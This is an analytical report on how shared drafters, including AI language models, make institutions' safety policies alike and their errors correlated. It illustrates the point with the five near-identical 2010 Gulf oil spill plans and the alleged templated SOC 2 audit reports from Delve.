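# AI-assisted drafting and the loss of diversity among institutional safety policies

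## The question and the ideas it rests on

A safety policy sets out which hazards an institution faces and what it will do about them. The term covers banks' risk frameworks, oil companies' spill-response plans, hospitals' infection rules and the technical standards that engineers follow. Companies that build advanced AI now also write safety policies about the dangers of their own products. Few institutions have written their policies entirely on their own. Consultants, trade associations and template sellers have long supplied much the same text to many clients.

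Large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to write and edit on request, have joined these suppliers. More than a billion people have adopted them and use them most often for writing, editing and generating ideas, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). A few companies make the leading models, so a hospital in Leeds and a port authority in Rotterdam may, without knowing it, send similar requests to the same model, or to two models trained on much the same text.

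Their policies might then converge, meaning that they grow more alike over time, and the institutions might come to overlook the same hazards at once. An error in a policy can be a hazard left out, a false assumption, or a measure that would not work. Errors are independent when one institution's mistake makes another's no more likely, and correlated when they tend to occur together. At the extreme lies the shared omission, a hazard missing from every policy in a group. No study appears to have measured the effect of AI on any of this directly, by collecting the policies of a group of institutions before and after they took up AI drafting and checking what each one left out. The worry rests instead on a chain of four claims, and the evidence for them comes mostly from other settings:

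1. A shared drafter (a consultant, a template or an AI model that writes for several institutions) makes their texts more alike.
2. The likeness reaches the substance of the policies, meaning the hazards they list and the measures they choose, as well as the wording.
3. Policies with the same substance contain the same errors.
4. Errors that fall together do more harm than the same number of scattered ones.

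The claim about wording has the most support. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment from what came before. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes this as a centralising tendency, which people then absorb into their own speech and writing. Studies reviewed in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that people who write with a model drift towards one style, even when their models come from different companies. A fall in the variety of texts or ideas across a group of writers is usually called homogenisation, and it can happen while each text gets better.

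*Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?* (2026) measured the similarity between policies on AI use at universities and business schools. It used a language tool called SBERT to turn each policy into a list of numbers, then compared policies by the cosine of the angle between their lists. A score near 1 means that two policies match in wording and meaning, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated. A single score doesn't show whether policies share phrases or ideas, and shared ideas matter more for safety.

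In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Gordon Burtch (2026) measured similarity in wording and in substance separately. He studied code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a website that runs data-science competitions, and compared submissions within each contest in two ways. One measure compared short runs of text and gave more weight to unusual ones, and the other compared numerical representations of the code's intent and approach. Submissions had become more alike in their literal text, but Burtch found no evidence that their approaches had, so growing similarity in wording is not enough to show growing similarity in substance. It is doubtful how far this result applies to safety policies, because contestants win by finding a better approach than their rivals, while safety officers have no such incentive to write an unusual fire plan. Different wording can also hide similar substance.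 Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, points out that a model can use a broad vocabulary and still convey essentially the same meaning each time. Similarly, five safety policies could have no sentence in common and still list the same hazards.

The closest tests of shared errors concern machine-learning systems that make decisions about people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) propose a component-sharing hypothesis, which is that decision-makers who share training data or models will produce more uniform outcomes, so that the same individuals get bad results everywhere. Sharing training data reliably had this effect on standard fairness tests. Sharing models gave mixed results, which depended heavily on how each user had adapted the model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work showing that many tasks have many equally accurate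 models that disagree about individual cases, so accuracy does not force systems to make the same errors. This evidence applies to policy drafting only by analogy, but it suggests that an institution might avoid some of its neighbours' errors by adapting a common model to its own circumstances.

The claim about harm is partly arithmetic and partly a question of what joint failure costs, which economists have studied most closely in banking.

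### Why institutions grew alike before AI

Sociologists use the term isomorphism for the process by which organisations in one field grow alike. The standard account is Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000). It starts from the paradox that once a set of organisations has settled into a recognisable field, rational people who try to change their organisations make them more and more similar. DiMaggio and Powell attribute this to coercive pressure (from law), mimetic pressure (from imitation) and normative pressure (from professional training).

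Coercive pressure comes from the state and from anyone else an organisation depends on for money or legitimacy. If a regulator licenses only clinics whose infection plans follow a fixed set of headings, every clinic will use those headings, and the plans will tend to omit hazards that have no heading.

Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because people who do not know what works copy others who seem to know. Governments did this during the COVID-19 pandemic. Luigi Curini, Gianmarco Daniele and Piero Stanig, in *Decision-Making in the Dark* (2025), used daily data to trace how restrictions spread among the OECD countries, a group of mostly rich states, between January 2020 and March 2022. According to a summary of the study, *Countries Imitated COVID Tightening—But Not Reopenings*, governments copied one another when tightening restrictions but not when lifting them. Such imitation can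 spread a precaution quickly and then leave it in place longer than needed.

Normative pressure comes from the professions. Safety managers who took the same course and hold the same certificate use the same hazard checklist at each employer they work for. If the course omitted a hazard, the checklist omits it at every one of those employers.

In practice, these pressures mix. In *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, Harrison (2024) retells one of DiMaggio and Powell's cases, the New York public television station WNET. Cuts in government funding had made the station anxious not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and it came to resemble any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell likened consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the planter of American folklore, spreading "a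 few organizational models throughout the land". A consultant of this kind is effectively a shared drafter. Later research has found more consistent support for imitation than for coercion or professional norms.

Given this history, similarity between two policies doesn't by itself show that the AI model that helped write them made them alike. They may match because the same law governs both institutions, or because their writers trained together.

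*Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling*, a review of this literature, explains that organisations often decouple their formal structure from their productive work. Hospitals with identical policies may therefore run their wards quite differently. This gives some protection against a shared omission, since experienced staff may guard against a hazard that their policy never mentions. But it also means that staff at every hospital could neglect a hazard that all their policies mention.

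### Likeness without copying

The pressures that DiMaggio and Powell described all work through people who look outward, at a regulator, a rival or a profession. In *Artificial intelligence as a mechanism of algorithmic isomorphism*, Endacott and Leonardi (2024) propose a way for organisations to become alike without anyone looking outward. In the manuscript version, *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, they called this "endogenous isomorphism" because the change begins inside the organisation.

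The argument is that a company selling an AI tool pools data from all its customers because no single customer produces enough to train it. The company then trains the tool to choose the action most likely to produce a desired result across all those customers, so its choices suit the average user. Each organisation that starts using the tool adopts the average practice, usually without knowing whose data went into it, and the organisations become more alike without copying one another.

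Endacott and Leonardi illustrate this with a scheduling agent from a company they call Time Wizards, which arranged meetings on its users' behalf. They interviewed five of its developers and fifteen users, and interviewed thirteen of the users again six to nine months later. The lead data scientist said that after looking at a million meetings, he could tell that people at a given point typically want to say "one of these twenty things". Salespeople made up a large share of the customers, and the developers had optimised the agent to book as many meetings as it could. The calendars of users in other jobs filled up like a salesperson's. One of these users joked that the developers had forgotten lunch. Another, who oversaw company partnerships for the government, found that the agent left him no time for his own work unless he blocked it out.

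The recollections of fifteen people, with no comparison group, are only an illustration, and scheduling is very different from writing a safety policy. Endacott and Leonardi's example of predictive text is closer to policy writing. A person types "I hope", and the email program suggests "this finds you well", although the writer may have been about to say "you're staying safe". A similar substitution in a safety policy would replace a hazard specific to one site with a hazard common to most sites.

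The effect may be weaker in policy drafting, for three reasons. The scheduling agent acted by itself, whereas somebody usually reads a draft policy before an institution adopts it. A language model can also take in a plant's incident log and site plan before it writes, so how closely its draft resembles the average policy depends partly on what the institution supplies. And some Time Wizards users became more aware of their own habits when they saw the agent depart from them; a safety officer might react to a bland draft in the same way. Separately, Endacott and Leonardi concede that they may have described only the spread of practices, not a deeper institutional change. This matters little for safety, because the spread of practices is enough to carry an omission from one policy to the next.

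*Algorithmic isomorphism* (Galang, Nylund and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for a stronger process, in which deep-learning algorithms replace people in determining the form that organisations take. The paper is theoretical, and an institution whose board debates and signs an AI-drafted policy is far from meeting its definition. The chain of four claims requires only a weaker version, in which people stay in charge but many of them start from the same average draft.

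### The arithmetic of a shared miss

Suppose that n institutions each write a policy, and that each misses a given hazard with probability p. With probability r they share a single draw, so that either all of them miss the hazard or none does. Otherwise they draw separately. The probability that every institution misses the hazard is then

P(all miss) = r·p + (1 − r)·pⁿ

The term r·p comes from the shared draw, and (1 − r)·pⁿ comes from separate draws that all happen to go wrong. In this model, r is also the correlation between any two institutions' misses.

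When five institutions each miss a hazard with probability p = 0.1, the probability that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, if they always draw separately, and about 0.05 if they share a draw half the time. The expected number of misses, n·p, is 0.5 in both cases. An inspector who graded the policies one at a time would notice no difference, because each institution still misses one hazard in ten.

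If the shared drafter is better than the people it replaces, so that p halves to 0.05 while r stays at 0.5, average quality improves and the expected number of misses falls from 0.5 to 0.25. But the probability that all five institutions miss the hazard is now 0.025, which is 2,500 times the probability for independent drafters at p = 0.1. To reduce the joint risk to 0.00001 at the same r, the drafter would have to miss only one hazard in 50,000.

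| Five institutions | p | r | Expected misses | Nobody misses | All five miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent drafters | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.00001 |
| Separate drafters who err alike a little | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Shared drafter, no better | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Shared drafter, twice as good | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.025 |

A shared drafter also makes it more likely that no institution misses the hazard, and less likely that some miss it while others do not.

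The multiple of 2,500 depends heavily on the assumption that the human drafters err independently, and the sceptics have a good case against it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, call independent errors implausible for people and algorithms alike. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. People who draft safety policies separately presumably share blind spots too. If their r was already 0.1, they would all miss the hazard with probability 0.01, and the shared drafter's 0.025 is only two and a half times as high. If their r was 0.25, the two figures are the same. Once r is well above zero, the pⁿ term is negligible and the comparison depends almost entirely on r·p, so halving p offsets a doubling of r. The dispute therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured for safety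 policies: how similar institutions' errors were before AI, how much AI increases that similarity, and how many errors it removes.

An institution deciding for itself has little reason to consider r, because its own policy improves when p falls, whatever other institutions do. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed a similar problem that can arise under monoculture, where many users depend on the same or very similar systems. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, and each chooses between its own way of ranking the applicants and a more accurate public one. In some cases, each firm does better with the public ranking whatever the other does, yet the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own methods. This loss can occur without any unexpected shock. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025)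 extends the argument to courts, where a shared system could lead many judges to overlook the same extenuating circumstances.

The hiring result only partly applies to safety policies. It depends on rivalry, because a candidate hired by one firm is no longer available to the other, whereas two hospitals can both list the same hazard. For policies, then, a more accurate shared drafter does raise average quality, and the danger is that policies miss the same hazards. But rivalry also protects job-seekers in a way that has no counterpart in safety. Hedden and Raghavan show that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared ranking leaves just as many people jobless as separate rankings would, since every job is still filled. They contrast this with film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor and pass over the rest. Safety policies resemble the awards because nothing guarantees that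 at least one document covers each hazard.

### When variety helps and when a common text is better

Whether a joint miss is worse than scattered ones depends on whether the institutions check or help one another. If each guards only its own site, the total loss is the sum of the separate losses. Five accidents in one week then do as much harm as five in different years, so r doesn't matter and the best drafter is the one with the lowest p. Variety helps when one institution can catch what another missed. For example, a contractor's plan may cover a hazard that the plant owner's plan leaves out, or a regulator with its own list may query the gap. One catch is enough in such arrangements, so what matters is the probability that everyone misses the hazard.

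Variety also lets institutions learn by comparison. If two ports store the same chemical under different rules and only one has a fire, both learn something about the rules. Untangled's *The Responsible AI Cage*, a newsletter essay about companies' responsible-AI documents, argues that a field full of similar principles, ethics frameworks and advisory boards can optimize but cannot adapt, because it has no contrast to learn from once the dominant approach stops working.

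That is an assertion, but Hedden and Raghavan prove something like it for a simplified case. People arrive one after another and choose between two options without knowing which is better. Each person picks the option with the better record so far. When everyone sees the same record, an early run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option permanently. When people belong to separate groups that see only their own records, some group is likely to keep choosing it, and over a long enough period the combined results identify the better option more often. Hedden and Raghavan are sceptical of most complaints about monoculture but consider this one perhaps the most compelling. They add that a little randomness, or a minority who ignore the recommendation, can provide the missing exploration. Separate groups also can't learn from each other's results until someone compares their records.

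The case for a common text is stronger where institutions must act together. Fire crews from neighbouring towns need one evacuation signal, and a mediocre signal that everybody knows is better than two excellent ones. The case is also stronger where the realistic alternative is a bad policy or none. A small clinic without safety staff may gain far more from a competent standard draft than its neighbours lose through the added similarity, because its p in the formula starts high and can fall a long way. A common text is also easier to check. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be simpler to detect and remove when hiring outcomes trace back to one algorithm instead of many interacting ones. Similarly, one good review of a common safety policy can find an omission, and one correction can fix every copy, provided somebody does the review and the institutions adopt the correction.

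Hedden and Raghavan answer much of the criticism by proposing an ensemble, which pools many separate judgements into one that everybody uses. In their hiring simulations, with 1,000 candidates in each run, the ensemble chose the best people, separate rankings did nearly as well, and a single ordinary ranking did worst. For safety policies, five institutions could draft separately, merge their lists of hazards and all adopt the merged text. With independent errors at p = 0.1, the merged list would miss a hazard only when all five drafts had missed it, which would happen one time in 100,000, compared with one time in ten for each institution's own draft. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are always practical, because somebody has to do all the separate work first. Here that means five full drafts, and a long merged list that keeps every false alarm. Most of the benefit also disappears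 if the five drafters rely on the same model. At r = 0.5, the merged list would still miss the hazard one time in twenty.

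## Five oil spill plans written by one contractor (2010)

On 20 April 2010 a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas, wrecked the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven workers. BP's well was still leaking on 15 June, when the heads of five oil companies appeared before a US House subcommittee. Its members wanted to know whether ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell were any better prepared than BP. The committee had reviewed the spill-response plans of all five companies.

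One Houston firm, The Response Group, wrote all five plans, each more than 500 pages long. The firm had about 35 employees, according to the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper. In the transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2013), the subcommittee's chairman, Edward Markey, says that the covers were different colours but the content was 90 percent identical. Markey did not explain how he got this figure. The plans shared assumptions, physical resources and copied errors, which differ in their origin and in how much harm they could do.

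### Copied slips

Four of the plans discussed how to protect walruses, which, according to Markey, had not lived in the Gulf for 3 million years. Three listed a phone number for Peter Lutz, a University of Miami marine scientist who had died in 2005, four years before ExxonMobil filed its plan.

These mistakes would have done little harm in a spill. Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, called them an embarrassment but pointed out that Lutz's university could still help and that the numbers in the plan still worked. James Mulva of ConocoPhillips said the companies needed to update their plans more often.

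The slips are stronger evidence of a common source than the similar wording is. Editors of old manuscripts infer that two copies have a common ancestor when both contain the same mistake, because two scribes are unlikely to make it separately. Five careful writers might describe the Gulf in similar terms, but they would not each make the mistake of including walruses. The slips also show that an error can get past many readers. Four companies submitted plans that mentioned walruses, and the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that then regulated offshore drilling, approved all four.

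It is less clear how the walruses got into the plans. Tillerson said they came from a broad study of marine mammals that the MMS also used in its own environmental statements. Lawmakers suspected that somebody had pasted in text from documents about the Arctic, according to McClatchy Newspapers' *Gulf spill raises questions about role of oil consultants* (2010). If Tillerson was right, The Response Group spread an error that began in the regulator's own material.

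McClatchy also found copied text in the environmental analyses that companies submit for individual drilling sites. R.E.M. Solutions, a Houston consultancy that listed ten employees, prepared three for Rooster Petroleum, Tana Exploration and Marathon Oil. The sites were hundreds of miles apart, but the analyses had identical fonts and footnotes, and all three mistakenly included the word "emissions" at the same point in the same sentence. Each analysis stated eleven times that a spill was unlikely to have an impact, given the industry's proven equipment. The MMS exempted all three projects from further environmental review.

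### Shared assumptions

Henry Waxman, the chairman of the full committee, read out what BP's plan prescribed for a blowout that neither the crew nor a remote safety system could stop. BP would activate its response plan and "assemble a team of technical experts to respond to the situation". He then read the passage from ExxonMobil's plan, which was the same apart from the company's name and one missing word. The Chevron and ConocoPhillips plans had the same passage. Shell supplied no equivalent text, but Waxman said Shell would have used the "top kill" (pumping heavy mud into the well) and the "junk shot" (clogging it with debris), both of which had already failed at BP's well.

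The passage names no technique for stopping the oil, a shared omission that is much more serious than the walruses. Five separate drafters probably would not have filled the gap. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes the staff of the presidential commission on the spill, who found that BP had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except a relief well, a second well that takes months to drill. The other companies had nothing better. When a member asked the executives for any idea that BP had not already tried, none offered one. Independent drafters might still have described the gap more honestly. If one plan had stated that a blowout could run for three months, the MMS would have had a reason to question the other four.

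The companies were also similarly confident about how much oil they could handle. In its plan, BP claimed it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day. Chevron and Shell each claimed more than 200,000, and ExxonMobil more than 150,000. On the day of the hearing, the government estimated the actual flow at 20,000 to 40,000 barrels a day. BP was capturing about 15,500 barrels a day with a cap on the well, and oil was coming ashore.

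Bart Stupak, who led the committee's investigations, asked Tillerson how ExxonMobil could control a spill four times as large with the same contractor. Tillerson replied that the permit guaranteed only a response "to the maximum extent practicable" and had never guaranteed that oil would stay off the beaches. Under further questioning he said of such spills, "We are not well equipped to handle them." He said the plan included the worst-case scenario because the MMS and the Coast Guard required companies to calculate it by the agencies' methods.

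### How much the regulator explains

Tillerson's last point has a good deal of force. Federal rules prescribe how to work out the amount of oil that a company's equipment can recover. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Calculating response equipment effective daily recovery capacities* (2012) gives a formula that was probably the same in 2010:

daily recovery capacity = manufacturer's rated throughput over 24 hours × 20 percent

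A skimmer, a machine that lifts oil off the water, might be rated at 1,000 barrels an hour, or 24,000 a day. The company may count only 4,800 of those daily barrels, to allow for darkness, waves, temperature and the condition of the oil. Every company that follows the rule makes the same assumption, whoever writes its plan. The Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 173-182-348* uses the same formula for spill planning in Washington State and refers to federal criteria, so the assumption extends beyond the Gulf. However, equipment owners there can apply for a different figure if they can document performance in real spills and laboratory tests.

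The formula measures how much oil the equipment could collect if the oil were right in front of it. Equipment with a combined rating of 1.25 million barrels a day counts as able to recover 250,000, even if the oil has spread so thinly that the skimmers collect mostly water. Lois Capps, a member of Congress from California, quoted a document from Transocean, the rig's owner, which put recovery at rarely more than 15 percent of the spilled oil, even in the best conditions. The 20 percent in the rule is a share of the equipment's capacity, so a company could meet the rule in full and still leave most of a spill in the sea.

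McClatchy's review offers a rough way to separate the regulator's influence from the contractors'. Consultants had drafted all or part of more than 20 Gulf drilling plans that the MMS approved in 2009 and 2010, and nearly all of these had the flaws that critics found in BP's. Two other Houston firms, J. Connor Consulting and K. Camp & Associates, had prepared plans very similar to those from R.E.M. Solutions. But BP's own drilling plan for the well that blew out listed no consultant among its preparers. The same weaknesses thus appeared in plans by several consultants and in one apparently written without any, which suggests a cause common to all the drafters. Kieran Suckling of the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, blamed lax review. He argued that consultants knew what wording the MMS would accept, so nobody had a reason to pay for new analysis. The firms also had ties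 to the agency. Jodie Connor, president of J. Connor Consulting, had sat on an MMS spill-response team as an industry representative, a kind of professional link that sociologists count among the causes of isomorphism.

On this evidence, the contractor is probably the reason the sentences match and the walruses and the dead scientist appear in more than one plan. The regulator's methods explain much of the false confidence about volume, and the missing technique reflects the state of the industry's technology. This attribution is a judgement, since nobody appears to have systematically compared plans by different drafters under the same rules.

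The companies were much less alike in how they drilled. Charles Gonzalez, a Texas congressman who supported offshore drilling, remarked that they seemed to agree on how to contain and clean up a spill but not on how to drill a well. Tillerson said that ExxonMobil would have used a different well design and a different cement, and would have tested the cement before removing the heavy mud that kept the well under control. The other companies' executives had an obvious motive to distance themselves from BP, and BP America's chairman, Lamar McKay, said that to his knowledge the design was not unusual for the Gulf. Still, the contrast is plausible, because a company can lose its well through a drilling mistake but needed a response plan mainly to get a permit. ExxonMobil's response plan did depart from the common text in one place, a 40-page appendix on dealing with the press that included 13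 ready-made press releases, compared with 9 pages on removing oil.

### Shared resources

All five companies relied on the Marine Spill Response Corporation for equipment. BP, Chevron, Shell and ExxonMobil also named the same second contractor to organise the removal of oil. Every plan relied on the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant (a chemical that breaks oil into droplets) stored at Kiln, Mississippi.

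Waxman presented this as further proof of "cookie-cutter" planning. Tillerson defended the similarity, saying that the plans looked alike because the companies shared boats, skimmers and floating barriers, and that the industry should have a single unified plan. The other witnesses made much the same argument, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *House panel cites similarities in majors' spill plans* (2010).

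Tillerson was right as long as only one spill happened at a time. Large spills are rare, so five separate fleets would sit idle for years, while a common fleet can go in full to whichever company needs it. But each company had counted the whole stock as available to itself, so the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant appeared in five plans as if there were 110,000. Each plan could be accurate about a single spill, but no two companies could have carried out their plans at once. An attentive reader could have caught the walruses in any one plan, and an engineer could have challenged the recovery formula, but nobody could have found the double counting without comparing the plans.

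Sharing resources would have done the most harm if two spills had coincided. The second company's equipment would already have been in use on the first company's spill, or the two would have had to divide it. Either way, the damage would probably have been more than double that of one spill. BP did not expect its relief well to succeed until mid-August, almost four months after the blowout, and hurricane season had begun. A hurricane can hit several companies' platforms on the same night. John Watson of Chevron told the subcommittee that earlier storms had toppled platforms and caused spills. Michael Doyle, a member from Pennsylvania, said the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had warned that the government could not handle a second spill at the same time.

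Two weeks after the hearing, Waxman, Markey and Stupak wrote to the four other companies to ask what equipment they had left. They noted that the response to BP's spill had also drawn in reserves from the west coast and Alaska. *Waxman, Markey, Stupak Question Oil Companies on Spill Response Plans* (Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, 2010) summarises the letters. There was no second deepwater blowout that summer, so the joint failure remained hypothetical.

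More varied drafting would not have removed this danger. Five firms writing five original plans would have listed the same fleet, because no other fleet existed. The remedy was more equipment, or an agreement on who would get it first. Because The Response Group had written all five plans, it was better placed than any one of its clients to see that the plans relied on the same equipment.

### Who should have noticed

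Parker Griffith, a member from Alabama, thought the complaint was misguided. He said that airlines have similar disaster plans and that emergency rooms all over the country treat chest pain in a similar way. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying group, was more cautious about the drilling documents, telling McClatchy that it could not judge whether the similarities were a problem or "the legitimate use of similar language to describe similar situations".

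Both arguments are sound but incomplete. Plans from two companies that drill in the same water under the same rules should say many of the same things, and original prose has no value in an emergency. But emergency rooms treat chest pain every day, so doctors soon notice a bad instruction and can correct it everywhere. The oil companies had hardly ever had to use a plan for a deepwater blowout. Joe Barton, the committee's senior Republican, who was not hostile to the industry, said that the contingency plan had amounted to crossing one's fingers and hoping that the blowout preventer, the valve assembly on the seabed, would work. If a shared text has not been tested in use, a careful reader has to find its errors instead.

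No one appears to have accepted that job. The American Petroleum Institute said that regulators judged whether the documents were adequate. Officials at the Department of the Interior, which oversaw the MMS, said that the companies were responsible for what they submitted, and that the law gave the agency only 30 days to approve or reject a drilling plan. At the hearing, Tillerson and Watson both pointed to the MMS's rules and guidelines. Connie Goers, who founded R.E.M. Solutions, referred McClatchy's reporter to her clients. Familiar wording probably made careful review less likely, since an official who has approved a paragraph several times has little reason to read it closely again.

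### After the spill

On 2 June 2010 the Obama administration ordered companies to resubmit their Gulf drilling plans with more environmental information, but the order did not mention consultants. The government also reorganised and renamed the MMS, and the Department of the Interior asked Congress for more time to review plans. In November the department issued a notice requiring operators to show they had equipment to contain a blowout on the seabed.

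The presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported in January 2011. Rusch, in *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, quotes its conclusion that neither industry nor government had prepared adequately for the risks of deepwater drilling. The commission called for a new approach to spill planning and an independent safety agency. It also warned against simply transferring response methods from the Gulf to the Arctic, which is a fair objection to templates in general. Most of these reforms concerned what plans should contain and who should check them, but did not address who should write them.

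The 20 percent formula remains in the current federal rules, in the eCFR's *Calculating response equipment effective daily recovery capacities*. No published comparison of the later plans seems to exist, so it is unknown whether they became more distinct. The plans will probably remain much alike as long as companies apply the same formula and rely on common equipment.

### From a contractor to a language model

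The Gulf plans are direct evidence that one drafter can put the same false statements into several institutions' policies, and that company and government reviewers can miss them. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Congress examined the five plans only after one had failed. No one knows what the plans would have left out if a different firm had written each one.

The case is only an analogy for AI drafting, and an important difference is that the errors in the Gulf plans recurred word for word, so the committee could find them by comparing the documents. A language model usually writes each draft anew, so it would be less likely to give three companies the same dead man's telephone number and more likely to give them the same unfounded assumption in different words. Without identical wording, investigators would lose their easiest clue to the shared assumption, which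 is the more dangerous error.

A model could also do better than The Response Group did. It could remove the walruses in seconds if given a list of the species in the Gulf, and it could tailor a plan to one well far more cheaply than a firm of 35 people could. But it would have calculated the recovery capacity with the same formula, because the rule required it.

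## Near-identical security audit reports from Delve (2026)

Small software companies need a SOC 2 report before they can do business, and many, like the oil companies in the Gulf, buy most of the document from a supplier. In the report, a certified public accountant gives an opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data. In March 2026 a group of anonymous former customers, writing as DeepDelver (2026) in *Delve*, accused Delve, a San Francisco startup that helps companies obtain these reports, of generating hundreds of them from one template. They also accused Delve of writing the accountants' findings, whereas the oil companies' plans had a shared drafter but a separate reviewer. Delve denies the accusations, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on them.

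### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. These reports give independent assurance to the customers of firms such as cloud providers and payroll processors, as Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains. Corporate purchasing departments demand a SOC report from their software suppliers and tend not to investigate further once they have it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

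The company describes its system and lists its controls, measures such as daily backups or reviews of who has access to what. The accountant then explains how they tested each control and what they found, and gives an overall opinion. A Type II report covers how the controls worked over a period, three months for many of Delve's clients. Jeff Brown, a security specialist quoted in IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), points out that such a report covers only specific controls for a limited time and was never a guarantee of security.

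A startup with ten employees seldom has anyone who has prepared for a security audit before. Compliance software gives it ready-made policies and a list of tasks, and connects to its cloud accounts to collect evidence. Most suppliers of the software are not accounting firms and cannot give the audit opinion, so they often refer the startup to a firm that can. The savings can be large. Delve's salespeople told DeepDelver's company to expect 10 hours of work instead of hundreds. They lowered the price from $15,000 to $13,000 in negotiation, then to $6,000 once the company made clear it was considering a competitor.

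Accountants were complaining about templated audit reports before anyone accused Delve. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told Journal of Accountancy that if you took any five reports from some suppliers, "they're all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". O'Brien's firm competes with the cheaper auditors, so he had an incentive to criticize them. A leak later let outsiders check for this kind of duplication themselves.

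### What the leaked drafts show

In December 2025 an email told several hundred Delve clients that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports had been open to the public. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, wrote to clients that the email's claims about the audits were false. But he confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, so the drafts are probably genuine.

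DeepDelver worked from 575 text files, of which 494 were draft SOC 2 reports (259 of them Type II) and 81 were forms for ISO 27001, an international security standard. Longer company names and larger logos pushed text down the page, which made side-by-side comparison difficult, so the group searched all the files for particular sentences. One sentence about software that scans laptops appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 drafts, and the ungrammatical phrase "an organization-wide Information Security Policies" appeared in 492.

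The same sentence appears in 493 of the 494 drafts, or 99.8 percent. This shows that nearly all the drafts took that sentence from one place, but not how much else they had in common. Some outlets misread these figures. Analytics Drift, for example, reported that 493 reports were 99.8 percent identical. DeepDelver says that clients supplied only a signature, a few paragraphs about the company, a network diagram and a chart of key staff, and that everything else came from the template, but it gives no overall measure of similarity.

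Small edits are better evidence of a single master file. Drafts from before early August 2025 lack the word "The" at the start of a sentence about organisation charts, and later drafts have it. Hundreds of people writing separately would not all have made that change in the same week.

The most striking similarities are in the accountants' results. All 259 Type II drafts state that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because the company had had none, and the same verb is missing from the sentence each time. All 259 also state that there had been no significant changes in key staff and that no customer had left. If each company independently had a 95 percent chance of keeping every customer for the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be less than two in a million. At 99 percent it would be about 7 percent, so a single such result could be luck. But if each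 company also had a 99 percent chance of avoiding each of the other two events, and all three were independent, the chance that all 259 companies avoided all three would be about 1 in 2,500. Luck is even harder to believe because every draft also gives, under the control for cyber insurance, a conclusion about security incidents that has nothing to do with insurance.

So the text almost certainly did not come from observing each company. This does not prove fraud, because a form can have default answers that somebody later corrects. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had filled in its own details, which supports the claim that the conclusions came before the evidence. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports for the companies Ziina and Cluely, found that the only change to the text was the auditor's digital signature, and says the same is true of the rest.

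Comparing documents also can't show whether an auditor looked at any evidence, since an honest auditor might test everything and find that the default text was right. The main evidence on that question is the group's own experience. One member's company received a report confirming daily backups, independent directors and signed agreements with contractors, but the member, an anonymous and unhappy customer, says it had none of them. The 494 drafts probably covered fewer than 494 companies, because the spreadsheet included test entries, with strings like "sdf" in place of a company's name, and several entries for one client.

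### Which parts should match

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says overlap in structure and language is to be expected because most compliance platforms offer a fixed set of controls based on standards from the AICPA and others. It also says that the templates came from auditors, and that drafts are only starting points because independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports.

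The first point is stronger for some parts of the report than for others. The third column of this table is a judgement based on who should write each part and what that part should depend on.

| Part of the report | Proper author | Likeness to expect | What DeepDelver reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security criteria | AICPA | Complete | Not in dispute |
| List of controls | Company, often with its software supplier | High | Identical |
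| System description | Company | Low, apart from headings | Common sentences in 493 of 494 |
| Test procedures | Accountant | Fairly high within one audit firm | Identical in all 259 |
| Test results | Accountant | Low where they depend on events | Identical in all 259 |

Delve's reply is reasonable for the list of controls. DeepDelver also examined 322 public web pages where Delve's clients displayed their security measures, and found the same 51 controls on 321 of them. Small software companies that use similar cloud services and are audited against the same criteria might well choose the same 51. Still, the standard leaves some room for the lists to differ. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told Journal of Accountancy that readers should ask whether the controls reflect the risks of the company's industry. The more serious complaint about these pages is that they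 showed the controls as complete before the client had done any work.

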